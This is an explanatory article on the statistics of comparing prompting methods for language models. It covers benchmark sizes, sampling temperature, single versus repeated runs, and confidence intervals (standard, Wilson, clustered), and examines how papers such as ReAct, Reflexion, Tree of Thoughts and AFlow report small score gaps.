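# Comparing Prompting Methods for Language Models: What Single Runs, Fixed Temperatures and Small Gaps in Benchmark Scores Can Show

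## What does it mean for one prompting method to beat another on a benchmark?

A language model is a program that continues a prompt one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The wording and layout of the prompt affect how often the continuation contains a right answer. A *prompting method* is a fixed procedure for querying a model without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some methods just add a sentence to the prompt, while others are programs that call the model hundreds of times and combine the results. To compare methods, researchers run them on a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of questions or programming problems (*items*) that a computer can mark, and report the percentage each method gets right. A paper that proposes a new method typically reports that it scores a few percentage points higher than older ones, and "a few points higher" can mean at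 least three different things.

### Four methods, from cheap to expensive

The cheapest method is simply to ask. The prompt holds the question, some instructions and perhaps a few solved examples, and the model replies with an answer. (Prompts with solved examples are *few-shot*; prompts without them are *zero-shot*.)

*Chain of thought* has the model write out intermediate steps before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by rewriting the solved examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The direct version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the direct example it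 answered 27, but after the worked example it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached the correct answer, 9. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised the score of an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Chain of thought requires the model to generate more text, and the Kojima version also needs a second call to extract the answer from the reasoning.

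*Self-consistency* samples several chains of thought for the same question and keeps the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question. This raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, but required generating roughly forty times as much text. The method only works when different chains can arrive at the same answer, so it suits questions with numerical answers but not essays.

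Tree search interrupts the reasoning to choose among partial solutions. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Tree of Thoughts* on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. One prompt has GPT-4 list possible next steps, and another has it grade each resulting position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program then keeps the five best positions and repeats the process, for three steps in all. This solved 74% of the puzzles, against 4% for chain of thought, but generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 67 for one chain of thought. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search covers around 70 positions with four model calls each, or about 280 calls per puzzle.

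### What the items are and how a computer marks them

On mathematics benchmarks, the marking program checks only the final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder benchmark of school competition problems. Its solutions put the final answer in a box, and its marking rules treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Marking only the final answer gives full credit for a right number reached by bad reasoning, which Cobbe and colleagues point out does happen.

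Code benchmarks run the model's program against *unit tests*, small checks that a function returns the right output for a given input. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the HumanEval problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has three tests per problem. The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems solved by a single attempt; *pass@k* is the share for which at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues generated 200 attempts per problem and calculated pass@k from those, because a count based on only k attempts is noisy. For k = 1, this is the fraction of all attempts that pass. A score reported as pass@1 may therefore rest on one attempt per problem or on 200.

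Question answering needs looser rules. MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) avoids the difficulty by offering four options, so only the letter counts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has short free answers that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One item asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out, and the answer is Malfunkshun. *SQuAD* (2016) defines two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. *Exact match* gives a point only if the answer matches an accepted answer word for word. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words by combining the fraction of the model's words that are in the accepted answer with the fraction of the accepted answer's words that the model produced. "The band Malfunkshun" would score 0 on exact match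 and 0.67 on F1.

The papers that introduced these benchmarks give the following counts, apart from AIME's, which follow from the format of the competition.

| Benchmark | Typical item | All items | Items for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problem | about 8,500 | about 1,000 (1,319 in the released file) |
| MATH | Competition problem | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| AIME | Harder competition problem | 15 per paper, two papers a year | 30 for one year |
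| HumanEval | Python function to write | 164 | 164 |
| MBPP | Short Python task | 974 | 500 |
| HotpotQA | Question spanning several articles | 112,779 | 7,405 (development set) |
| MMLU | Four-option question, 57 subjects | 15,908 | 14,079 |

(*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives 14,042 for MMLU's test set, a difference too small to matter here.) These sizes are upper limits, since many papers test on only a sample. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 of HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions. The number of questions determines how many of them a point represents. Two points on HumanEval are about three problems, while a single problem on one year of AIME is 3.3 points, so a two-point lead can't occur there in one run.

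### Sampling, temperature, runs and seeds

At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Temperature* controls how random the pick is. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token (*greedy decoding*). This should give the same text every time, but in practice it doesn't always.

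Some methods need random sampling. Wang and colleagues took a vote among forty chains of thought, so they sampled at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 to make the chains differ. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that passes.

With sampling, a method has some chance of solving each item. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single attempt by their largest model passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Each attempt either passes or fails, and the score of a *run* (one application of a method to all the chosen items) is the sum of these outcomes. Some of them will change if the method is run again.

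A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed on the same software should reproduce the same random choices. What those choices affect depends on the experiment. Wei and colleagues averaged one model's results over five seeds, but they used greedy decoding, and each seed shuffled the order of the solved examples in the prompt. In another experiment, five seeds might mean five fresh samples of every answer.

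### Three claims inside "A beats B"

Yao and colleagues also ran a simple version of their tree search on 100 random GSM8K problems. Direct questions scored 51, chain of thought 86 and tree search 90. Nobody needs much statistics to believe that chain of thought helped there. The step from 86 to 90 is harder to read (they themselves call the improvement slight), and it depends on which of these claims a reader has in mind:

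- Method A scored higher than method B on this run.
- A would score higher than B on these same items, on average over many runs.
- A would score higher than B on new items of the same kind.

The claim that one method beat the other in this run is true if the answers were marked correctly. The claim that it does better on these items across repeated runs is subject to *prediction noise*, the variation in results when the same method answers the same items again. The claim that it does better on new items is also subject to *data noise*, the variation that comes from which items happen to be in the test. Averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same items.

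Researchers who compare prompting methods mostly want to know which will do better on new items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that on most tests, people care about the underlying ability more than the specific questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accordingly treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe". The pool is a fiction, since people wrote the problems in a benchmark like HumanEval rather than sampling them. But without some such assumption, a score on HumanEval's 164 problems gives no basis for predicting performance on new ones.

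If a whole measurement were repeated many times, the scores would vary. The *standard error* is the typical distance between one of these scores and the value it estimates. A *95% confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the measured score, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. One of Miller's invented models scores 83.6% on HumanEval with a standard error of 3.2 points, which gives an interval from about 77% to 90%. The *p-value* of a gap is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large if the two methods were equal. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the methods are equal, and a large p-value doesn't show that they are.

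The standard error applies to the claim about these items if each repetition reuses them, and to the claim about new items if each repetition draws new ones. A method that always produced the same text for a given item would have a standard error of zero when the items are reused, but could still have a large one when new items are drawn.

Here is an invented test of 100 items, in which A beats B by two points.

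| Kind of item | Items | A's chance on each | B's chance on each | A solved | B solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 100% | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| Toss-up | 30 | 50% | 50% | 16 | 14 |
| Too hard | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 76 | 74 |

A real experimenter sees only the 76 and the 74. A did beat B in this run, but it is not better on these items, because the two methods have the same chance on every one of them and would both average 75. The whole lead comes from the toss-ups, where A happened to get 16 right and B 14. If one reran both methods on these items many times, one or the other would finish at least two points ahead in about 70% of the reruns, which gives a p-value of 0.70. The matching 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to +10 points. Because the lead is entirely due to chance, it gives no reason to expect A to win on new items either.

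Even if each method always gives the same answers, a lead on one set of items doesn't show that the method would lead on new ones. Suppose both methods solve 70 of the 100 items, neither solves 20, A alone solves 6 and B alone solves 4. A again scores 76 and B 74, now on every run, so A does beat B on these items. But suppose also that, in the larger pool, items that only A can solve are exactly as common as items that only B can solve. A test containing ten items that only one method can solve will then split them evenly only about one time in four. The rest of the time, one method will lead by at least two points, and it will keep that lead on every rerun with the same 100 items.

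## How are comparisons of prompting methods usually run and reported?

To tell which of those three claims a table of scores can support, a reader needs to know the model, the number of items and how the researchers picked them, the number of runs, the temperature, and how much the scores vary. Most method papers report only some of these facts.

### Five well-known method papers

Besides self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts, discussed above, three more methods are useful here because later papers often take them as baselines or copy their set-up.

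In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model alternates between reasoning and actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia article. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model that fails writes a note on what went wrong, then tries again with the note in the prompt. For programming problems, it writes its own unit tests to check its solutions. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) automates the design of the method. One model repeatedly rewrites a *workflow*, a program that makes several model calls and combines the results, and a search procedure builds on the versions that score well.

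| Method | Paper | Main model | Items | Runs | Temperature | Spread reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Yao and colleagues, 2022 | PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, number not stated (500 at random in an appendix); 134 ALFWorld games | Not stated for HotpotQA; six prompts on ALFWorld | 0 | Average and best of six on ALFWorld |
| Self-consistency | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | PaLM-540B and others | Whole test sets, where answers are public | 10, averaged | 0.5 or 0.7 | Standard deviation, at most 0.5 points |
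| Tree of Thoughts | Yao and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 100 Game of 24 puzzles | 100 samples for simple prompts; apparently one for the search | 0.7 | None for Game of 24 |
| Reflexion | Shinn and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | HumanEval, MBPP, 40 LeetCode problems, 100 HotpotQA questions | Not stated; 8 for one small model | 0.7 on HotpotQA; not stated for code | Standard deviation for the small model |
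| AFlow | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | Six benchmarks | 3, averaged | 0 | None in the main tables |

None of the five gives a confidence interval or a p-value for the gap between two methods in its main tables.

Wang and colleagues ran self-consistency ten times, sampling 40 reasoning chains per question each time. On GSM8K, that is more than half a million chains for a single model. The standard deviation across runs (how far a run typically falls from the average) was at most 0.5 points on every task, so they left it out of the main tables and mentioned it in a footnote. That is a fair way to report prediction noise, but not data noise.

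In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues sampled the direct prompt and the chain-of-thought prompt 100 times per Game of 24 puzzle, so their success rates of 7.3% and 4.0% are well measured on those puzzles. The 74% for tree search seems to come from a single pass, because the paper calculates the main experiment's cost as $0.74 times 100 puzzles. The puzzles were chosen for difficulty rather than at random. They were numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 games sorted by how long people need to solve them. The 74% is therefore a score on fairly hard puzzles, as intended, and not an estimate for Game of 24 in general.

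Reflexion's headline result is 91.0% on HumanEval, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues don't state how many runs produced either number, and elsewhere in the paper they give the GPT-4 baseline as 82%. The paper's only comparison with repeated runs and a measure of spread is in an appendix, where they ran a much weaker model, StarChat-beta, eight times with and without Reflexion. Both versions averaged 26%, with standard deviations below half a point, so Reflexion showed no gain. They conclude that only stronger models can correct themselves, which may well be right, but they didn't publish the same eight-run check for GPT-4.

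The ReAct paper reports two HotpotQA scores for ReAct with PaLM-540B. In the main table, the score is 27.4, two points below chain of thought at 29.4. In an appendix, where Yao and colleagues compare PaLM with GPT-3 on 500 random questions, it is 29.4. They don't comment on the difference, which is as large as the gap they describe in the main text as ReAct "slightly" lagging behind chain of thought.

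### The AFlow suite

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six benchmarks, two each for question answering, code and mathematics. In one of these, DROP, the model reads a paragraph and answers questions that require some counting or arithmetic. They compared AFlow with direct questions, chain of thought, self-consistency with five answers, three other hand-designed methods, and ADAS, an earlier system that also searches for workflows.

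| Benchmark | Items chosen | Measure | Direct question | Best rival | AFlow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1,000 at random | F1 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 4.3 |
| DROP | 1,000 at random | F1 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval | All | pass@1 | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 3.1 |
| MBPP | All | pass@1 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 83.4 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K | All | Share solved | 92.7 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 0.7 |
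| MATH | 617 of the hardest level, from four topics | Share solved | 48.6 | 50.8 | 56.2 | 5.4 |

The AFlow paper's protocol has several strengths. It uses a random fifth of the items for the search and tests only on the other four fifths, so these scores come from items that the search never used. The paper also reports its own runs of the rival methods, with the same model and test items, and averages three runs.

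"All" of GSM8K could mean all 8,500 problems or only the 1,319 in the released test file, which affects how much evidence a gap of 0.7 points provides. The abstract's overall gain of 5.7% is relative. The average score on the six benchmarks was 80.3, against 76.0 for self-consistency, and the difference of 4.3 points is 5.7% of 76.0. Reading the 5.7% as percentage points overstates the gain by about a third.

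Four fifths of HumanEval is 131 problems, and all eight HumanEval scores in the main table, each an average of three runs, correspond to whole numbers of problems (87.0% is 114, 91.6% is 120, 94.7% is 124). If three runs differ from one another, their average is a whole number of problems only about one time in three, so the three runs at temperature 0 probably came out nearly the same. But the paper also tests the methods with another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, at temperature 1, and seven of those eight scores are whole numbers of problems too, which is harder to explain. The paper doesn't report the individual runs or a standard deviation, either of which would show how much the runs varied.

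Zhang and colleagues calculated standard deviations during the search but did not report them. Their program runs every candidate workflow five times on the validation items and records the mean and standard deviation. They explain that this gives more accurate feedback to the model that rewrites the workflows. They also knew that small benchmarks are noisy, and chose GSM8K for a closer analysis of the search partly because its size avoids "fluctuations in improvement due to small data size".

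### More recent practice

Later papers in this line of work report smaller gains. *A²Flow* (2025) also generates workflows automatically, but has the model work out the reusable building blocks that AFlow's designers wrote by hand. It reports improvements over leading baselines of 2.4% on general tasks and 19.3% on embodied ones (tasks in a simulated physical environment). If the 2.4% is a relative gain, like AFlow's 5.7%, it comes to about two points on scores near 80. Papers also still commonly test on a sample of a benchmark, as KGCaRe does with 500 HotpotQA questions.

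The best view of how settings vary comes from a neighbouring field, the training of models to reason about mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, listed the settings behind the published scores of 21 models on AIME 2024, a test of 30 questions. These are some of them:

| Model | Temperature | Answers per question | Longest answer allowed, in tokens |
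|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (four sizes) | 0.6 | 64 | 32,768 |
| Open-RS (three versions) | 0.6 | 32 | 32,768 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 0.6 | 16 | 32,768 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 5 | 32,768 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 4 | 3,072 |
| s1.1 (two sizes) | 0 | 64 | 32,768 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 32,768 |
| Oat-Zero (two sizes) | 0 | 1 | 3,000 |

All of these models have a score called pass@1, but it is an average over 1,920 answers for DeepSeek's models and is based on 30 for LIMO. The developers also used at least seven different software packages to run the test, not counting those they wrote themselves. When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran a group of small models in a single standard set-up, many scores fell well below the published ones. These projects changed the model's weights, not the prompt, so the list is evidence about how people measure performance rather than about prompting. It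 does show that a gap between two papers' scores can reflect different settings as well as different methods.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review to count how often researchers use statistics at all. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts read and classify those. Only 16.0% of the 445, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

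The 16% figure needs two qualifications, though neither would make it a majority. The papers in the review propose benchmarks, not prompting methods, and a statistical test is less necessary for showing that a benchmark is hard than for claiming a three-point lead on it. Classifying the papers also required judgement, and when a second expert read 46 of them, agreement across all the questions was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review praises GSM8K, whose creators reported several runs with standard deviations in 2021, so anyone who used that benchmark had an example to follow from the start.

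### What the rules and tools ask for

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, must fill in a checklist, which includes a question about whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. According to the guidance, they should also state which source of variation the error bars capture. They may answer "No" to the question if they give a reason, and the conference's example of an acceptable reason is that error bars would have taken too much computation.

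Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source package, both print a standard error next to a score. This applies to a single method's score, so researchers comparing two methods still have to calculate the standard error of the gap between them. Many evidently don't report even the printed standard error in their papers.

In *Recurrent Residual Quantization*, a recent paper on *quantization* (compressing a model's weights), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy with the LM Evaluation Harness, averaged it over five benchmarks, and treated differences of up to 0.1 points as ties. They took this threshold from "common reporting practice" in their field rather than from an estimate of the error in the scores. A rule for ties is better than none, but this threshold is useful only if the average is accurate to about 0.1 points,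 and the rule is no evidence that it is.

Government guidance began to appear in 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, AI 800-2, and took comments until March 31. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider research on the reliability of AI agents.

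In a companion report on the statistics, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that can estimate how hard each question is and separate the variation due to the questions from other variation in the scores. NIST tried the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Researchers could also use it to compare prompting methods, but they would need the result for every item, which a table of totals doesn't contain.

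Such guidance does not yet explain how to handle a three-point gap. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, issued a best-practice document on evaluations that excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, for which it cites AI 800-2 and other sources.

### Why the practice persists

Cost is the usual explanation for reporting a single run, and it is partly convincing for methods that make many calls. Yao and colleagues paid $0.74 per Game of 24 puzzle for tree search, compared with $0.47 for a hundred chains of thought. Ten runs of tree search over their 100 puzzles would have cost $740 instead of $74. The expensive method is usually the new one, so the results that matter most to a paper tend to come from the fewest runs.

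Cost does not fully explain why papers report few test runs or leave out estimates of noise. AFlow's search allows 20 rounds with five runs per candidate, or up to 100 passes over the validation items, but its final test used only three runs. More importantly, estimating data noise requires no extra model calls, because it needs only the per-item marks from a single run, which every researcher with a score already has.

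*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that evaluation software often treats a language model as a deterministic function, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Somebody who thinks of the model this way will see no reason to run it twice. The post also argues that the statistical tools already exist but have been adopted unevenly, which fits the contrast between the ten runs for self-consistency in 2022 and the single answer per question for LIMO and Oat-Zero in 2025.

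Authors often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers, partly to save money and partly because they can't rerun a system that isn't public. Yao and colleagues did this in the ReAct paper for the trained agents they compared with ReAct on an online shopping task, and Luo and colleagues did it for two rival compression methods. Copied scores usually come without item-by-item results, so nobody can check whether the two methods failed on the same questions. If the earlier paper gave no measure of spread, the new paper can't include one for those scores either.

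A footnote in the ReAct paper shows how much a comparison can depend on where the scores for the simpler methods come from. ReAct reports its own HotpotQA measurements for three simpler methods, and the footnote gives the scores another paper had reported for the same three.

| Method on HotpotQA | Measured for the ReAct paper | Reported in the other paper |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 28.7 | 27.1 |
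| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 33.8 |

ReAct scored 27.4. That is 1.3 points lower than simply asking the question scored in the ReAct paper's own runs, but 0.3 points higher than the score another paper reported for that baseline. The ReAct paper prints both baseline scores. When a paper only copies its baselines, readers can't tell whether the copied scores are higher or lower than the ones it would have measured itself.

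By convention, authors print the highest score in each column of a results table in bold, whether it leads by ten points or by a tenth of a point. The ReAct paper tests two ways of combining ReAct with self-consistency. One is in bold for HotpotQA, where it leads the other by 0.9 points, and the other is in bold for FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, where it leads by 2.6. Bold type presents the highest estimate as the winner, which can make an error bar seem unnecessary. The word "significant" can have a similar effect. Shinn and colleagues write that Reflexion beats all baselines on HotpotQA "by significant margins", but report no statistical test. In ordinary English the phrase only means that the margins are large, but a reader with some training in statistics may assume that somebody calculated a p-value.

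### The defence that large effects need no test

Many researchers would reply that they can see when a method works, and they are right about many of the best-known results. Tree search solved 74% of 100 puzzles, with a standard error of about 4 points, and beat chain of thought by 70 points. Self-consistency raised PaLM's score by 17.9 points on more than a thousand GSM8K problems. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Yao and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt, and the worst ReAct version (48%) beat the best version without reasoning (45%). A p-value would add nothing to the first two results, and in the third, comparing the six versions serves the same purpose as a statistical test and is easy for anyone to understand.

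AFlow came first on all six benchmarks, which is much less likely to happen by luck than coming first on one. Its lead on HumanEval, four problems out of 131, is weak evidence by itself.

That defence applies only to particular results, but papers often omit statistical tests for whole tables. The paper with the 17.9-point gain on GSM8K also lists, in the same format, a gain of 1.1 points for the same model on a set of easy science questions. On LeetCode problems, Reflexion doubled GPT-4's score from 7.5% to 15.0%, a change from three problems solved to six.

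Large effects have also become rarer on these benchmarks because newer models leave less room for improvement. In 2022, PaLM with chain of thought failed on 43.5% of GSM8K. Two years later, when Zhang and colleagues put the questions directly to GPT-4o-mini, it failed on only 7.3%. No method could have gained more than those 7.3 points, and the best one they found gained 0.8.

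## How far can the choice of test questions move a score?

A gain of 0.8 points could easily come from the choice of test questions. When a score is the share of questions solved, a formula gives the size of this effect from the score and the number of questions.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a method can solve a share *p* of some large pool of questions, and a benchmark is a random draw of *n* of them. The mark on each item is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so the average mark is *p*. A solved item lies 1 − *p* above that average, and a failed one lies *p* below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

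p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent marks add up, so the number of solved items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by *n* to get a score divides the variance by *n*², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows the true *p*, so researchers put in the measured score. For a method that scores 80%, the formula gives these values:

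| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 | 65.7% to 94.3% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 164 | 3.1 | 73.9% to 86.1% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 500 | 1.8 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 1,319 | 1.1 | 77.8% to 82.2% |

The row for 30 items corresponds to one year of AIME, 164 to HumanEval, 500 to MBPP's test set and 1,319 to GSM8K's. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so HumanEval would need about 650 problems to bring its error down to 1.6 points. The error also depends on the score. On HumanEval it is 3.9 points for a method that scores 50% and 1.7 points for one that scores 95%.

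These intervals describe one method's score. When two methods answer the same items, much of the random variation from the choice of items affects both scores alike, so the error of the gap is often smaller than the table might suggest. The formula covers prediction noise as well as data noise, because each mark from a single run includes that run's random variation.

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) doesn't suit marks with partial credit, such as F1 on HotpotQA. A method that earned half credit on every question would show no variation, yet the formula would give it the largest possible standard error. The general version divides the standard deviation of the marks by √n. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used this formula for F1 scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

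### When the test is a sample of a benchmark

A score on a few hundred items out of several thousand can serve as an estimate of two different things, with different errors.

A score on a sample of benchmark questions can estimate either the method's score on the whole benchmark or its performance on new questions of the same kind. For the whole benchmark, only the questions left out of the sample add uncertainty, so statisticians multiply the standard error by the *finite-population correction*, √(1 − n/N), where *n* is the number of questions in the sample and *N* is the number in the full benchmark. The correction doesn't apply to new questions, because the pool of possible questions is vastly larger than any sample.

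| Sample, at a score of 80% | Error as an estimate for the full benchmark | Error as an estimate for new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of HotpotQA's 7,405 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 131 of HumanEval's 164 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 of GSM8K's 1,319 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| All of GSM8K's 1,319 | 0 | 1.1 |

The choice of target hardly matters when the sample is a small part of a large benchmark, but it matters a great deal for a sample like AFlow's four fifths of HumanEval, where the correction cuts the error by more than half. The right-hand column is the one to use for a claim that a method is better at programming, rather than better at HumanEval.

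Both columns assume a random sample. Neither applies to a choice such as the hundred fairly hard puzzles in *Tree of Thoughts*.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, provides a check using real results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. The check covers 129 systems that had public results for each task and success rates between 10% and 90%. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks at random and recalculated the scores, which varied with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The formula with the correction gives between 6.9 and 7.6 points for systems that solve 50% to 70% of the tasks.

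### Small tests and scores near 100%

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), which says that the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell curve, however the individual marks are distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

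The formula fails most clearly at a perfect score. If a method solves all 30 problems of an AIME year, the formula gives √(1 × 0/30) = 0, and the interval has no width, as if the method were certain to solve every future problem. With 27, 28 or 29 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs past 100%. Both faults arise because the formula calculates the error from the measured score. A lucky score near the top therefore makes the estimated error too small and the interval too narrow.

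Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often the interval contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 artificial tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. The *bootstrap*, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed marks, had the same problem. If all 30 answers on a test are correct, the bootstrap estimates zero error, because every resample is also all correct.

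They recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* contains every true accuracy from which the measured score would be at most 1.96 standard errors away, with the error calculated at that true accuracy instead of at the measured score. Solving for the ends gives, for a measured score *s* and z = 1.96,

(s + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z/(1 + z²/n) × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²).

The other option is a Bayesian interval, which treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand and updates on the results. After *k* correct answers out of *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%. Either method takes a line or two of code.

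| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 28 of 30 | 84.4% to 102.3% | 78.7% to 98.2% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 156 of 164 | 91.8% to 98.4% | 90.7% to 97.5% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

For 30 out of 30, the Bayesian interval is 88.8% to 99.9%, so the choice between the two replacements matters much less than dropping the usual interval. Some researchers have already dropped it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares software for running coding agents, gives a Wilson interval of 61.3% to 85.8% for 34 tasks solved out of 45.

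In the simulation, the usual 95% interval contains the true value 92.5% of the time, averaged over all accuracies, and most of the shortfall occurs at accuracies near 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues call the result "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for the average. With a true accuracy of 95% and 100 test items, however, the usual interval contains the true value only about 88% of the time, compared with about 97% for the Wilson interval. Strong models now score around 95% on the older benchmarks. With a thousand items and an accuracy of 80%, the two intervals differ by a tenth of a point, so either is adequate.

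### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that each item is drawn independently. In DROP, many questions share a paragraph, and a model that misreads the paragraph may get several of them wrong. A score on a thousand such questions is therefore less precise than a score on a thousand unrelated ones.

*Clustered standard errors* allow for this. For each pair of questions in the same group, the calculation multiplies the two marks' differences from the average score. The product is positive when both marks are above average or both are below. Dividing the sum of these products by *n*² and adding the ordinary squared standard error gives the squared clustered standard error. Miller calculated both the ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, including MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and RACE-H, which tests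 reading comprehension.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Worth this many separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. DROP has almost ten thousand questions, but it measures a score about as precisely as a thousand unrelated questions would.

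Grouping matters less in a random sample of questions, because sampling splits up the groups. In a random tenth of DROP, each question is left with only about a tenth of the other questions from its passage. If marks within a passage are as closely related as in Miller's data, the ratio for 1,000 random DROP questions falls from 3.05 to about 1.4, which still raises an error of 1.3 points to 1.7. Taking all the questions from a few dozen passages would give a much larger error.

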